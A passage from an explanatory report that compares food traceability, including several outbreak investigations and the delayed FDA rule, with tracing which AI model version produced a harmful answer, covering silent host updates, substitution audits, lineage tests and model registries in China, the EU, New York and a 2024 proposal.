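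In 2016 Frank Yiannas, who then ran food safety at Walmart, asked staff to find out where the fruit in a packet of sliced mangoes came from. Walmart and IBM then built a trial system on a blockchain, a shared database designed so that nobody can alter old entries unnoticed. Walmart reported that this kind of search took almost seven days without the system and 2.2 seconds with it.

The two times measure different work. In the first trial, staff had to contact companies and wait for them to find their records. In the second, the companies in the chain had already agreed to share their data and entered it, so 2.2 seconds was only the time needed to look up the answer. The trial showed that a search can be nearly instant once every company has taken part, but not how to persuade a reluctant supplier to do so. A blockchain also preserves any wrong lot code that a company enters.

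### Too much lettuce and the wrong vegetable

Two days before Thanksgiving in 2018, US health authorities told people to throw away all romaine lettuce because investigators couldn't yet identify the source of an E. coli outbreak. Six days later, they narrowed the warning to lettuce from parts of California. Shoppers often couldn't use this advice because most packages didn't show where the lettuce came from. The industry agreed to start adding the growing region and harvest date. Researchers cited by the Congressional Research Service put the cost of the outbreak at $276 million to $343 million. Labels showing only the growing region would have spared growers elsewhere some of that loss.

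German authorities made a different mistake in 2011, during an E. coli outbreak that eventually killed more than 50 people. Many patients remembered eating raw tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce. On 26 May Hamburg's health authority announced that it had found dangerous E. coli on cucumbers from Spain. Within days, further tests showed that the cucumbers carried a different strain from the one making people ill. Shops had already stopped selling Spanish cucumbers, and growers' representatives estimated their losses at about €200 million a week.

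The actual source was sprouts from a farm in northern Germany. Few patients had mentioned sprouts, probably because they had eaten them as a garnish or in a mixed salad, so investigators asked restaurants for the ingredients of the dishes that groups of diners had ordered. They also traced the farm's deliveries, which could account for 41 clusters of illness. Further tracing pointed to fenugreek seeds from Egypt, which were common to the German outbreak and a second one near Bordeaux.

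The cucumbers came from an identifiable supplier, so better lot codes would not have prevented the mistake. The authorities had a contaminated product and a group of patients, and too readily assumed that the product had made the patients ill. Comparing the strains showed that it had not. Comparing the deliveries would also have helped, since the cucumbers could have caused the illnesses only if they had reached the places where people fell ill.

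In other outbreaks, investigators never find a food to trace. The FDA has investigated more than 50 outbreaks since 2024, and by April 2026 it had not identified the food in at least ten of them, which involved at least 300 patients. Patients may not remember what they ate two weeks earlier, or may have eaten the ingredient without knowing it. The Congressional Research Service doesn't attribute these failures to missing lot codes. Better records could help investigators learn which of several suspected foods share a supplier, but investigators must first identify foods to suspect.

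### The lettuce outbreak of 2026

In the summer of 2026, iceberg lettuce carrying Cyclospora, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, made thousands of people ill. Many had eaten at Taco Bell. Michigan officials reviewed the meals of 190 patients and found that 90% had eaten iceberg lettuce. This alone is fairly weak evidence, because lettuce is in much of what Taco Bell sells. Tracing the deliveries provided stronger evidence. On 16 July the FDA reported that its trace had converged on a single supplier of lettuce from Mexico, and the next day it named Taylor Farms de Mexico, which began a recall.

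The trace seems to have reached the right supplier without the new rule, but slowly. The FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026) dates the first illnesses to 22 June, while the recalled lettuce went to food-service customers from 29 June to 16 July. People must therefore have eaten contaminated lettuce before the first recalled shipment, and deliveries continued until the day before the recall. The final count was 12,883 confirmed illnesses in 21 states, including 570 hospitalizations and two deaths. The true number was probably higher, according to the CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026), because some people recover without being tested.

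Bill Marler, a lawyer whose firm represents many of the patients, blames much of the delay on missing lot codes. In *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, Marler (2026) writes that the records between packer and restaurant "likely" did not include a matching code. He may be right, but the FDA has not published how long each step took. Some of the delay had nothing to do with tracing, because it can take up to six weeks to establish that a patient belongs to a Cyclospora outbreak.

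The recall was also much wider than the suspected source. Taylor Farms said the FDA's trace pointed to one independent farm that grew less than 1% of US iceberg lettuce, yet the company withdrew all the iceberg lettuce it sourced from central Mexico (CIDRAP, *After withdrawing false-positive test, FDA says Taylor Farms lettuce still a focus*, 2026). Missing codes may not have been the reason, since a company in the middle of an outbreak has good reasons to recall more than it needs to.

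Investigators handled laboratory evidence better than their German counterparts had. On 18 July the FDA announced that a sample of the company's lettuce had tested positive, but a day later it withdrew the result as false. The recall stayed in place because investigators had linked the lettuce to the illnesses through what patients had eaten and where the restaurants had bought it.

### A rule that nobody has to follow yet

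Companies were supposed to comply with the Food Traceability Rule by 20 January 2026. In *Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* (FDA, 2025), the agency proposed moving the date to 20 July 2028. In November 2025 Congress barred the FDA from spending that year's funds on enforcing the rule before that date. It also told the agency to look for "additional flexibilities" in lot tracking.

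The FDA's main reason was that very few companies expected to be ready. Even well-prepared companies depended on suppliers that weren't prepared. Distributors had trouble getting lot codes from suppliers and passing them on at a reasonable cost, and many companies' computer systems couldn't exchange data. If one company fails to pass on the code, no company after it receives the code, including the shop or restaurant where an investigation normally begins.

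The agency rejected a phased start for the same reason, and because it thought food supply chains were too varied to divide into stages. It had chosen a phased start for medicines less than a year earlier. Deciding when each business should start would be harder for food, because the same business may pack one food, repack another and distribute a third.

The FDA's central estimate was that the delay would save companies $54 million a year and cost the public $91 million a year in lost benefits, averaged over 20 years. Both figures are very uncertain, and the savings could be anywhere from $3 million to $227 million a year and the lost benefits from $7 million to $260 million.

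Grocers welcomed the extra time. FMI, a trade group for food retailers, and the National Grocers Association cited complex requirements and burdens on the supply chain, according to The Food Institute's *FDA Delays Food Traceability Rule, Industry Rejoices*. FMI's members handle thousands of the listed foods every day (FMI's *Discussion Paper on Identifying Additional Flexibilities* (2026)). The fresh-produce association IFPA says that warehouses mostly track products and pallets, and that their systems were not built to confirm the lot code of each case a worker picks for an order. A pallet may hold several lots, and a worker may open a case to fill a small order. The law firm DWT (2026) reported that mixed lots and broken cases were among the main topics at the FDA's public meeting in June.

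Consumer groups want Congress to lift the ban. The Safe Food Coalition argued in August that one-step records slow investigations and lead to broad warnings like those about romaine in 2018 (Beach (2026), in *Coalition wants Congress to rescind delay of food traceability rule*). It also noted that the rule had already taken more than a decade to develop. Marler is less worried about the date than about the "flexibilities", because he thinks the lot code is the only part of the rule that makes a trace faster.

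This dispute is mostly about the last few steps, from the warehouse to the shop or restaurant. Industry's case is stronger for large outbreaks, where investigators can compare many restaurants and find the supplier without exact codes, as they did with the 2026 lettuce. When six patients all ate at one restaurant, investigators have no other restaurants to compare, and the code may be the only way to tell one production run from another. A US House committee has asked the FDA to run four pilot projects that trace food when restaurants, shops and warehouses don't record lot codes. The results would be more useful if the pilots included both small and large outbreaks.

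The FDA also plans to exempt some restaurants and other small food businesses with revenue between $250,000 and $1 million, according to *FDA meeting seeks to gather input on exemptions from Food Traceability Rule* (Beach, 2026). Public comments on lot-level tracking are due on 6 December 2026, according to *The food Traceability Rule has been law since 2022* (Marler, 2026). The funding law that carries the ban expires on 11 December, so Congress has to decide whether to renew it. The government is not ready either, since its auditors found in January 2026 that the FDA still hadn't set up the system it was supposed to build to receive and analyse companies' data.

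### Recording what went in

Each time a product is altered or combined with others, it needs a new code and a record of the codes it replaces. If the wash plant kept using one farm's code, the other seven farms would be missing from the trace. If it issued a new code but lost the list of farms, the trace would end at the plant. The plant has to make this record while the lots are still separate, because nobody can recover the list from a bag of shredded lettuce. The maker of a derivative model, such as the one behind the clinic's chatbot, is in a similar position.

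Even complete records can't narrow a recall to one lot if the lots were mixed or shared water. To recall 1,000 cases instead of 8,000, a plant has to keep the lots apart and change the water between them, as well as record the lot codes. This costs the plant money every day, while much of the benefit goes to the seven farms that did nothing wrong.

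## What counts as one version of an AI model

A lettuce processing plant gives each production run its own code because it may need to recall only that run. The clinic's software firm must also decide what each version number should identify. If it uses one number all year, it can't tell which patients talked to the faulty chatbot. If it issues a new number whenever anything changes, even the date in the chatbot's instructions, almost every conversation could have its own version, and the number won't help anyone find other patients at risk.

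### Names, releases and hashes

The simplest identifier is a product name, such as GPT-4o. Providers often treat this name as an alias, which they can point at a newer model at any time. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of common faults in software that uses language models, warns that the weights, instructions and safety filters behind an alias can change while the customer's code stays the same. It recommends requesting and recording a dated release, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20.

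The reliability of a release label depends on the company that maintains it. On 29 January 2026, the host Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512 (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). Together AI announced this in its public changelog, but customers who missed the notice would have kept recording the old name.

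A hash of the weights stays the same whatever the model is called, but it covers only the model file. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic made its Claude models' answers worse. The faults went undetected for weeks and, at their peak, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A hash probably wouldn't have revealed them.

The broadest way to define a version is by a manifest, a list of everything that shapes the chatbot's answer: weights, settings, instructions, tools, the documents it can search, filters and serving software (the program that runs the model). The firm hashes each item, then hashes the whole list.

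Serving software, the program that runs the model, also belongs on the list. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) sent 100 questions to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models. They set each model to always pick its most likely next word, which should remove chance, yet the services' answers never exactly matched those from their own copies. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) isolated the effect of the serving program by running five open-weight models on different programs under otherwise fixed conditions. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) cite that study as evidence that the program can change the answers even when the weights and settings are the same.

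### Five hard cases

Suppose an investigator has only one of these identifiers. The table shows whether it would reveal each kind of change.

| Change | Product name | Dated release | Hash of weights | Hash of manifest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm rewrites the chatbot's instructions | No | No | No | Yes |
| The host swaps in a compressed copy | No | Only if the host relabels it | Yes | Yes |
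| A router picks one of several models for each question | No | If recorded with each answer | If recorded with each answer | If recorded with each answer |
| Half of patients get a new model first | No | If recorded with each answer | If recorded with each answer | If recorded with each answer |
| The host updates something without notice | No | No | Only if the weights changed | Yes |

Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cheaper to run. The compressed copy usually gives very similar answers, so a host may see no reason to change the name, even though the file is different and has a different hash.

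Routers and staged rollouts can send requests to different versions at the same time, so the service has to log the version identifier with every answer. Even a perfect identifier won't help trace an answer if the firm records it only in its release notes. A public registry that lists only model families can't be used to tell any of the five cases apart.

The manifest hash detects the most changes but is the worst at showing what two versions have in common. Suppose three hospitals report overdoses linked to chatbots that have identical weights and instructions but different collections of drug leaflets. The chatbots' manifest hashes would look unrelated. If the firms had also kept a hash for each item in the manifest, investigators could see what the three chatbots share. A firm can't hash a web page before the chatbot finds it, so for live searches it would have to save the retrieved text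 with the answer.

The same model with the same manifest can still give different answers to the same question. Models normally choose words partly at random, and the other requests a machine is handling can slightly alter the calculation. If a chatbot gives the wrong methotrexate dose in 1% of conversations, an investigator who asks the question 100 times still has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of never seeing the error.

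### Bills of materials

A bill of materials is a manufacturer's list of parts. For an AI system, it would list the items in the manifest and where each came from, including the parent model and the training data. It would serve the same purpose as the lettuce plant's list of the lots used in a production run.

| Entry in the clinic's case | Who could check it |
|---|---|
| Hash of the model file | The host, or anyone who downloads the same file |
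| Name of the parent model | Anyone with both sets of weights |
| Medical texts used in training | The person behind the username, unless they published the texts |
| Instructions and filters | The software firm, or an auditor it lets in |
| Drug leaflets the chatbot can search | The firm, and the leaflets' publisher if the firm kept dated copies |
| Serving software and its version | The host |

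Only the party that wrote the list, or someone working for that party, can check most of the entries, and signing the list wouldn't make it true.

Special hardware could provide an independent check. Some recent processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which can produce signed evidence of the software and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues tested one with a fairly small model and found that it reduced the machine's output by less than 3% when handling 64 requests at once, and by 15% when handling one. The customer has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host, the host has to agree to offer the service, and somebody has to publish the correct hashes for comparison. Mathematical proofs of which model ran would remove the need to trust the chip, but one leading method takes several minutes per proof for a 13-billion-weight model, according to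 *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025).

### How often hosts change a model without notice

*Log Probability Tracking* also offers the best evidence on silent updates. Its researchers monitored 189 endpoints (addresses at which a host offers one model) for more than four months. Every hour they sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. When they asked hosts about some of the earlier changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

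The test can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, so some of the 37 changes may not have altered the weights. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, an endpoint would have about a 9% chance of changing at least once in the six weeks before the clinic's patient complained. But the rate differed a lot between hosts. The researchers found nine changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks and none across 19 at OpenAI.

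*Token-Efficient Change Detection* reports a second round of monitoring, which found eight lasting changes among 53 endpoints in 23 days, including the Together AI redirect. The method uses only the answers. It relies on questions for which a model is equally likely to start its answer with either of two words, because a tiny change in the weights tends to make one word more likely than the other. With an ideal 50–50 split, an unchanged model asked the same question three times will give the same first word every time in a quarter of cases. The chance of this happening on all five of five such questions is only about one in a thousand (0.25⁵), so five uniform results suggest that something has changed.

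*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that repeats a similar check every few hours and logs when each endpoint was stable and when it changed. If the monitor covered the clinic's host, an investigator could compare its log with the host's account of the week in question.

### Testing a service from outside

Asking a chatbot which model it is doesn't work well. Cai and colleagues instructed three models to call themselves LLaMA, made by Meta, and they generally did. Even without such instructions, models gave little more than a family name and a developer.

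In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) statistically compared a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. They gave both the same 25 unfinished paragraphs and collected about ten continuations per paragraph from each. Then they measured whether the two sets of continuations differed more from each other than each set differed within itself. Chance alone produces some difference, so they also compared the trusted model with itself many times and flagged a service only if its difference was larger than 99% of the differences in those comparisons.

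In the summer of 2024, *Model Equality Testing* tested 31 endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models and flagged 11 whose outputs differed from those of Meta's released weights. A flag doesn't prove that the host swapped the model, because compression or a settings error can have the same effect. Some of the differences, though, were as large as those between two unrelated models. Every Together AI endpoint passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI.

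Cai and colleagues found that classifiers using only text could not tell a model's answers from those of its compressed copy better than chance. They also found that when a host used a compressed copy for only 20% of answers, the text-only method from *Model Equality Testing* detected it no more often than its false-alarm rate. A host can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model.

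### A worked example

Suppose the investigator asks the advertised model to pick red, blue or green 1,000 times, then asks the suspect service 50 times.

| Answer | Advertised model, 1,000 answers | Expected in 50 | Suspect service, 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 600 | 30 | 20 |
| Blue | 300 | 15 | 20 |
| Green | 100 | 5 | 10 |

For each colour, square the gap between the actual and expected counts and divide by the expected count. The total is 100/30 + 25/15 + 25/5 = 10. With three possible answers, an honest service scores above 6.0 about once in 20 tests and above 9.2 about once in 100. The investigator would flag this service at either threshold. (Allowing for chance in the 1,000 reference answers as well lowers the score to 9.3.)

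With a threshold of 6.0, an investigator who tests 100 honest services will wrongly flag about five. Raising the threshold to 9.2 reduces that to about one, but more dishonest services will pass.

If the service sends only one question in ten to the substitute, the expected counts become 29, 15.5 and 5.5, which nobody could distinguish from an honest service's counts. A gap that small would add 10 to the score only after around 5,000 answers.

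In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked five questions of this kind 50 times each. They tested 16 current models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, substituting each model for every other. For the four models they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of verdicts were correct when the substitute answered every query. Auditing one of those four cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

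### Honest hosts that fail the test

A host can change a model's answers without changing the model itself. It may adjust the randomness of the output, penalize repeated words or add standing instructions. Miao and colleagues found that such changes can also trigger an alarm on their test.

Mei and colleagues at the company TokenRhythm tried to allow for this. They measure how surprising each of 200 answers would be if it came from the advertised model, adjust for the host's apparent level of randomness, and count the answers that still look odd. They set the threshold by running the real model under many legitimate settings. It ranges from five to eight odd answers, depending on the model and the length of the replies. Across 26 honest endpoints, the false alarm rate stayed at or below 6.9%. When they calibrated without the settings that discourage repetition, one version of the test flagged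 the model developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits.

One endpoint that openly adds its own instructions failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. These failures may be false alarms if a version is defined by its weights alone, since the weights may be exactly as advertised, but not if it is defined by its manifest, which is different.

The test detected most services that sent one in ten questions to a different model, but it did much worse when the two models were closely related. When the previous release of a Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform, supplied a quarter of the long answers, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time. This matters for incidents like the clinic's, because a faulty update may well replace a model with a very similar one.

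### What recent audits found

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer access to well-known models without documenting where the answers come from. They identified 17, used in 187 research papers. They then tested 24 endpoints at three popular resellers using fingerprinting, which recognises a model by its pattern of answers. Eleven endpoints appeared to use a different model from the one advertised, and three more were a poor match.

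In a controlled trial with six endpoints, the fingerprint test wrongly flagged endpoints serving the advertised model 3% of the time and missed substitutes 5% of the time. If the same false alarm rate held for the 24 real resellers, the expected number of false alarms would be less than one. The trial was small, but the false alarm rate would have to be many times higher to explain the eleven failures.

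The medical results are more worrying. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. The fingerprint test had identified the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three, though the match was poor at one. Either the test missed a substitute model, or the resellers were running the right model and something else was badly wrong. In both cases, a clinic that checked only the model's identity would have been falsely reassured.

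Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten commercial gateways, which give customers access to many companies' models through one account. Their classifier recognised 97% of GPT-5 answers from the official service, and between 13% and 97% from each of the nine gateways that offered GPT-5. Some providers also return a configuration code with each answer, called the system fingerprint, which typically changes when the model does. In repeated test conversations with GPT-4o, the official service returned a single code and one gateway returned four different ones. The code is a useful clue, though a dishonest gateway could presumably rewrite it before passing it on.

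Some discrepancies show up only on the bill. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) found that five resellers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens (the word fragments that services charge for) than the official service did for identical requests. Either hidden instructions added to each request or padded bills could explain the difference. Four resellers also returned requests to use outside tools after the researchers had switched tools off.

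### Matching a derivative to its parent

So far the investigator has known which model to compare with. Now the investigator has to find out whether the file that the clinic's software firm downloaded came from the AI lab's model, as the uploader said. A hash can't show this because it confirms only exact copies.

If both sets of weights are available, investigators can compare them directly. The order of the units inside a model is arbitrary, so two models trained separately from random starting points would line up unit by unit only by chance, while a derivative usually keeps its parent's arrangement. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares weights and internal activity layer by layer and combines the results into a p-value, the probability that two independently trained models would line up at least this well by chance. This lets investigators choose the false-alarm rate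 in advance. The paper tests the method on 21 models that share the Llama-7B design and have publicly documented ancestry.

When a suspected derivative's weights are unavailable, investigators can test only its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether those answers resemble the supposed parent's more than unrelated models' answers do. Across two collections totaling over 600 models, the test found 80–90% of the true derivatives, and 90–95% of the models it flagged were true derivatives. Its matches would be less reliable on a public download site, where a much larger share of the models would be unrelated. The largest models tested had 4 billion weights, so these figures may not hold for larger ones.

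Merging and distillation make a model's origins harder to trace. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, often by averaging them. The result may resemble every parent, but each less closely than if it had only one, and an investigator who tests only one candidate could miss the others. Distillation trains a model to imitate another model's answers. If the imitator started from unrelated weights, a weight comparison should correctly indicate that the two are independent, even though the imitator may have learned the same mistake about methotrexate. Matching answers without matching weights would therefore suggest distillation, though shared training data could produce the same pattern.

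### What the tests can prove in a dispute

The patient has one wrong answer, but the outside tests need dozens or hundreds of answers. They measure how a service behaves over many questions, so they can't establish which model wrote a particular reply. They also measure the service only as it is on the day of the test. If the firm replaced the model in March, testing the chatbot in April reveals nothing about the model used in February unless someone kept the old model's file or a set of its answers. A set of answers is cheap to keep. Miao and colleagues put the cost of 5,000 reference answers at between 6 and 96 cents for the same four models.

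A failed test is also weaker evidence than its error rate suggests. Suppose one service in 20 substitutes models, and a test has the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, 3% for false positives and 5% for false negatives. Among 1,000 services, it would correctly flag about 48 and wrongly flag about 29, so almost two in five flagged services would not have substituted models. Retesting with new questions would clear services flagged by chance, but not a host whose harmless setting shifts every answer. Zhang and colleagues write that a fingerprint match "supports but does not prove" which model is running.

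If the cloud company still has the model file, a hash match with the file on the download page is much stronger evidence. The investigator still needs the firm's records to show that the firm was using this file to answer patients on the evening in question.

The lineage tests are most useful when someone denies where a model came from. If the uploader claimed to have trained the medical model from scratch, a close match with the lab's weights would be hard to explain. But anyone could have downloaded the lab's model and trained it on medical text, and the weights would show the same close match no matter who did it. An investigator needs a verified signature or the download site's account records to identify that person.

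## Model registries: from a version to a legal person

Once the investigator knows which model the clinic's chatbot was running, they still have to find the company or person responsible for it. A model registry is an official list that ties AI models or systems to the organisations responsible for them. Governments keep similar lists of food plants, chemicals and medical devices. The closest parallel is probably the company register. In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) point out that a company has to name an agent who can accept legal papers for it, so anyone suing it knows where to send them.

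Software developers also use "model registry" to mean a company's internal catalogue of its own model files, hashes and test results. The clinic's software firm may well have one. It would be far more detailed than a public list, but outsiders couldn't search it and the firm could edit it. A licence goes further than a registry because it determines who may sell a product.

A register of developers lists companies but not their models. New York is creating one under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that the state had opened registration for companies that develop the most advanced models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a register adds little to tracing, because the head office of a company that size is rarely hard to find.

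### The 2024 proposal

McKernon and colleagues want each national government to register the most capable models before the public can use them. A model would qualify if its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations or 10¹⁴ tokens, or if it uses at least a trillion weights at once when it runs. For models that specialise in dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, the threshold would drop to 10²³ operations. These example figures exclude every model released before 2024.

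Under the proposed registry, the developer would have to be a legal entity and give its registered name, company number, address and an emergency contact. It would give each version a unique name and say whether that version was on the market or recalled. The entry would also cover the model's size, training data, security and the results of any safety tests. Twice a year the developer would confirm the entry or correct it. The proposed entry doesn't include a hash of the weights, so an investigator who found a model file on a host's machine couldn't look up its developer.

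Enforcement would rely mainly on customers. A business using a model large enough to qualify would have to check that the model was registered, or risk a fine. McKernon and colleagues compare this to US pharmacies' duty to check that a prescription for a controlled drug comes from a licensed practitioner.

### One entry for a whole family

Developers often release many variants of a model. OpenAI's GPT-3 family, for example, had at least fifty by 2024. To limit paperwork, the proposal lets a developer group similar versions into a family and describe only the most capable ones in full. A new version needs a full entry if it exceeds the previous best by about 20% in size, computing power or training data, or by a similar margin on a test of dangerous abilities. Otherwise the developer only has to report its name.

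A lab might register a model in January and release an update every month, none of them much larger or more capable. By December the registry would have a full entry for the original model and only names for the eleven updates. If the April release gave wrong doses and the May release fixed the fault, an investigator could still find whom to question, because all twelve names lead to the same lab. But the registry would not have the updates' release dates, so an investigator who wanted to warn patients would have to treat a year of conversations as suspect instead of a month, unless the lab opened its own records.

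The 20% rule suits the proposal's main purpose of helping governments watch for dangerous capabilities. But it works badly for tracing, because a little further training can change a model's advice on methotrexate without changing its size.

Developers would also have a reason to put everything into one family. McKernon and colleagues try to prevent this by holding the whole family to the strictest rules that any member triggers. They also require all members to have the same security and open-source status.

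### China's filing system

Since 2023, China has required companies to file generative models with regulators before offering them to the public. An application that calls another company's filed model goes through a lighter registration. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which runs the system, also tells the makers of these applications to display the model's name and filing number. A patient could therefore look up the number shown on the screen.

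The regulator publishes new entries in batches. Its list for March and April 2026 had 72 newly filed services and 49 newly registered applications, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026). An announcement in March had listed 48 new services.

In *China's AI Landscape*, Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab analysed more than 6,000 records from two of China's registries, up to November 2025. The records show who built what, where and roughly when, but they rarely distinguish versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, for example, share a single entry named "DeepSeek". Regulators meant one of the registries to track updates, but only a few developers refiled, in 2022 and 2023. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot repeatedly released new models in 2025, but the registry still has only one entry for each family.

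The review process may partly explain this. Qian found that approval usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months to deploy an existing one. If companies had to refile every update, they would need to leave a known fault in place for months or take the service offline. When a registry also serves as a licence, each entry means a long wait for approval, so companies will avoid making entries.

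Local governments pay companies to file. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million yuan (about $286,000) to 5 million between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of other cities offer one-time payments of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing. The five provinces that contain these cities account for more than 80% of the models developed and deployed. Qian warns that some entries may reflect the incentives more than technical progress.

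Paying companies to file could help tracing by giving them a reason to identify themselves. But a one-time payment gives them no reason to keep their entries current, and it may fill the registry with models that hardly anyone uses.

### The EU database

The EU plans to register AI systems, which are finished products such as the clinic's chatbot, rather than the models inside them. The European Commission's *Article 49* requires providers to register themselves and their systems before the systems go on the market, if the AI Act lists the intended use as high-risk. The list includes certain uses in schools, law enforcement and the management of workers. Police and migration systems go into a section that only officials can see, and countries keep their own lists of critical infrastructure systems.

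The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires a provider's entry to include contact details, the system's purpose, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still on the market. The entry must also include the trade name and any "additional unambiguous reference" that makes the system traceable. The provider seems free to choose this reference, so one firm could number every release while another used the same code for years.

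There is no field for the model a system runs on, so if two firms sold recruitment software that used the same faulty model, their entries might not show the connection.

A public authority that uses a listed system has to register that use in the database and link it to the provider's entry. If the system turns out to be faulty, investigators can look up which authorities to warn. Private employers don't have to register their use, so the provider has to find them from its own customer records.

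The European Commission's *Article 71* makes most of the database public and machine-readable. It also requires the names and contact details of people legally authorized to represent the provider or deployer, which an investigator needs most at this stage.

### Systems that their providers consider exempt

A provider may decide that its system poses little risk even though the Act lists its use as high-risk. In 2025 the Commission proposed that providers should no longer have to register such systems. Industry largely welcomed the proposal, while civil society groups and some legislators saw it as an enforcement loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. Parliament and the member states restored the registration requirement, The Brussels Times reported in *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*.

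They did shorten the form. Providers no longer have to summarise their reasons or list the countries where the system is available, but they must still state which exception they rely on. Losing the list of countries will make a recall a little harder. Dropping registration altogether would have done far more damage. A provider could then have kept its system out of the database by deciding that the strict rules didn't apply, and regulators might never have known there was a decision to check.

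### When registration starts

The amended law postpones the main high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

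The amendment didn't postpone the article on registration, which, read literally, has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Commission has only a trial website so far and plans to open the database in the second half of 2027. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, noted that companies might therefore have to register before the database opens. In practice they have a good excuse for not registering, because the amendment did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system.

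The Act will apply to most systems already on the market by then only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. In Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warns that the delay gives companies an incentive to launch the riskier systems early. If they do, some of the systems investigators most need to trace may never enter the database.

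The four registers would give the clinic's investigator very different amounts of help.

| Register | What gets an entry | Does the entry distinguish versions? | Likely entry in the clinic's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal | The most capable models | By name, often with no other details | Perhaps the AI lab's original model |
| China | Public generative AI services and the applications that call them | Rarely | The chatbot, under the software firm's name |
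| EU | Systems for listed high-risk uses | Only if the provider's own reference does | Probably none |
| New York | Large developers | No | The AI lab, if it is large enough |

The chatbot probably wouldn't be in the EU database because advising patients on doses is not a listed use. It may still be high-risk under the Act if it counts as a medical device, but the database doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason.

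### From an output to a name

McKernon and colleagues suggest that governments could connect a registry to an incident database so that officials could match each incident to a model. Officials could trace an incident to a legal person this way only if the model is registered, its entry is current, someone can match the output to the entry, and the investigator can reach the party named in it.

Whether a model is registered depends largely on who made it. A company that sells to other businesses has a lot to lose by staying off the list. Regulators don't know whom to fine for the clinic's medical model, so the person who posted it under a username risks very little by not registering. The duty on customers would shift responsibility to the software firm, which regulators can find. But that duty covers only models above the thresholds, and a model that runs on a few rented machines would probably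 fall well below them. Much lower thresholds would bring in thousands of low-risk models, which McKernon and colleagues want to avoid. They also doubt that prosecuting individual users would be worth the effort, so a person who runs an unregistered model at home would probably face no consequences.

Registering the finished product works better for open-weight models. The software firm has to register its chatbot whether it built the model, bought it or downloaded it from a stranger. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the AI Act's exemption for many open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones. The register would then identify the firm, which would have to explain where it got the model.

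Company names and addresses in registry entries rarely change, so checking them twice a year is probably enough. Models change more often, sometimes without the developer's knowledge. If hosted models changed at random at the average rate Chauvin and colleagues measured, about 35% would change at least once between six-monthly registry updates. The EU requires providers to keep entries up to date but sets no interval for checking them.

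Matching the output to an entry is the hardest part, because registries don't record models' outputs. China's display rule helps, but a dishonest service could show another company's filing number, just as the sellers of fake Ozempic used genuine serial numbers. That company could deny producing the output, and the investigator would need logs to check.

A registry could help more if it stored a hash of each version or, for models whose weights are secret, a set of reference answers. Investigators could then check whether a file or service was what its provider said it was.

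The named party is easiest to reach when it is in the same country. The AI Act also applies to foreign providers that sell in the EU or whose systems' output is used there. A foreign provider can appoint an authorised representative in the EU to carry out its duties, including registration. Investigators can write to the representative, but it may not have access to the provider's logs. China's registry leaves out Chinese companies' overseas operations, so a patient in Europe who used a Chinese service might find no entry for it. A registered company may also have closed by the time someone is harmed.

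A registry mainly supplies one of the five links, from a version to legal persons. It can't identify the session or account, or determine which of the named parties has to answer for the harm. Investigators need other records to find out which version was running, so a firm with poor logs would be hard to investigate even if its registry entry were perfect.

### Objections to registries

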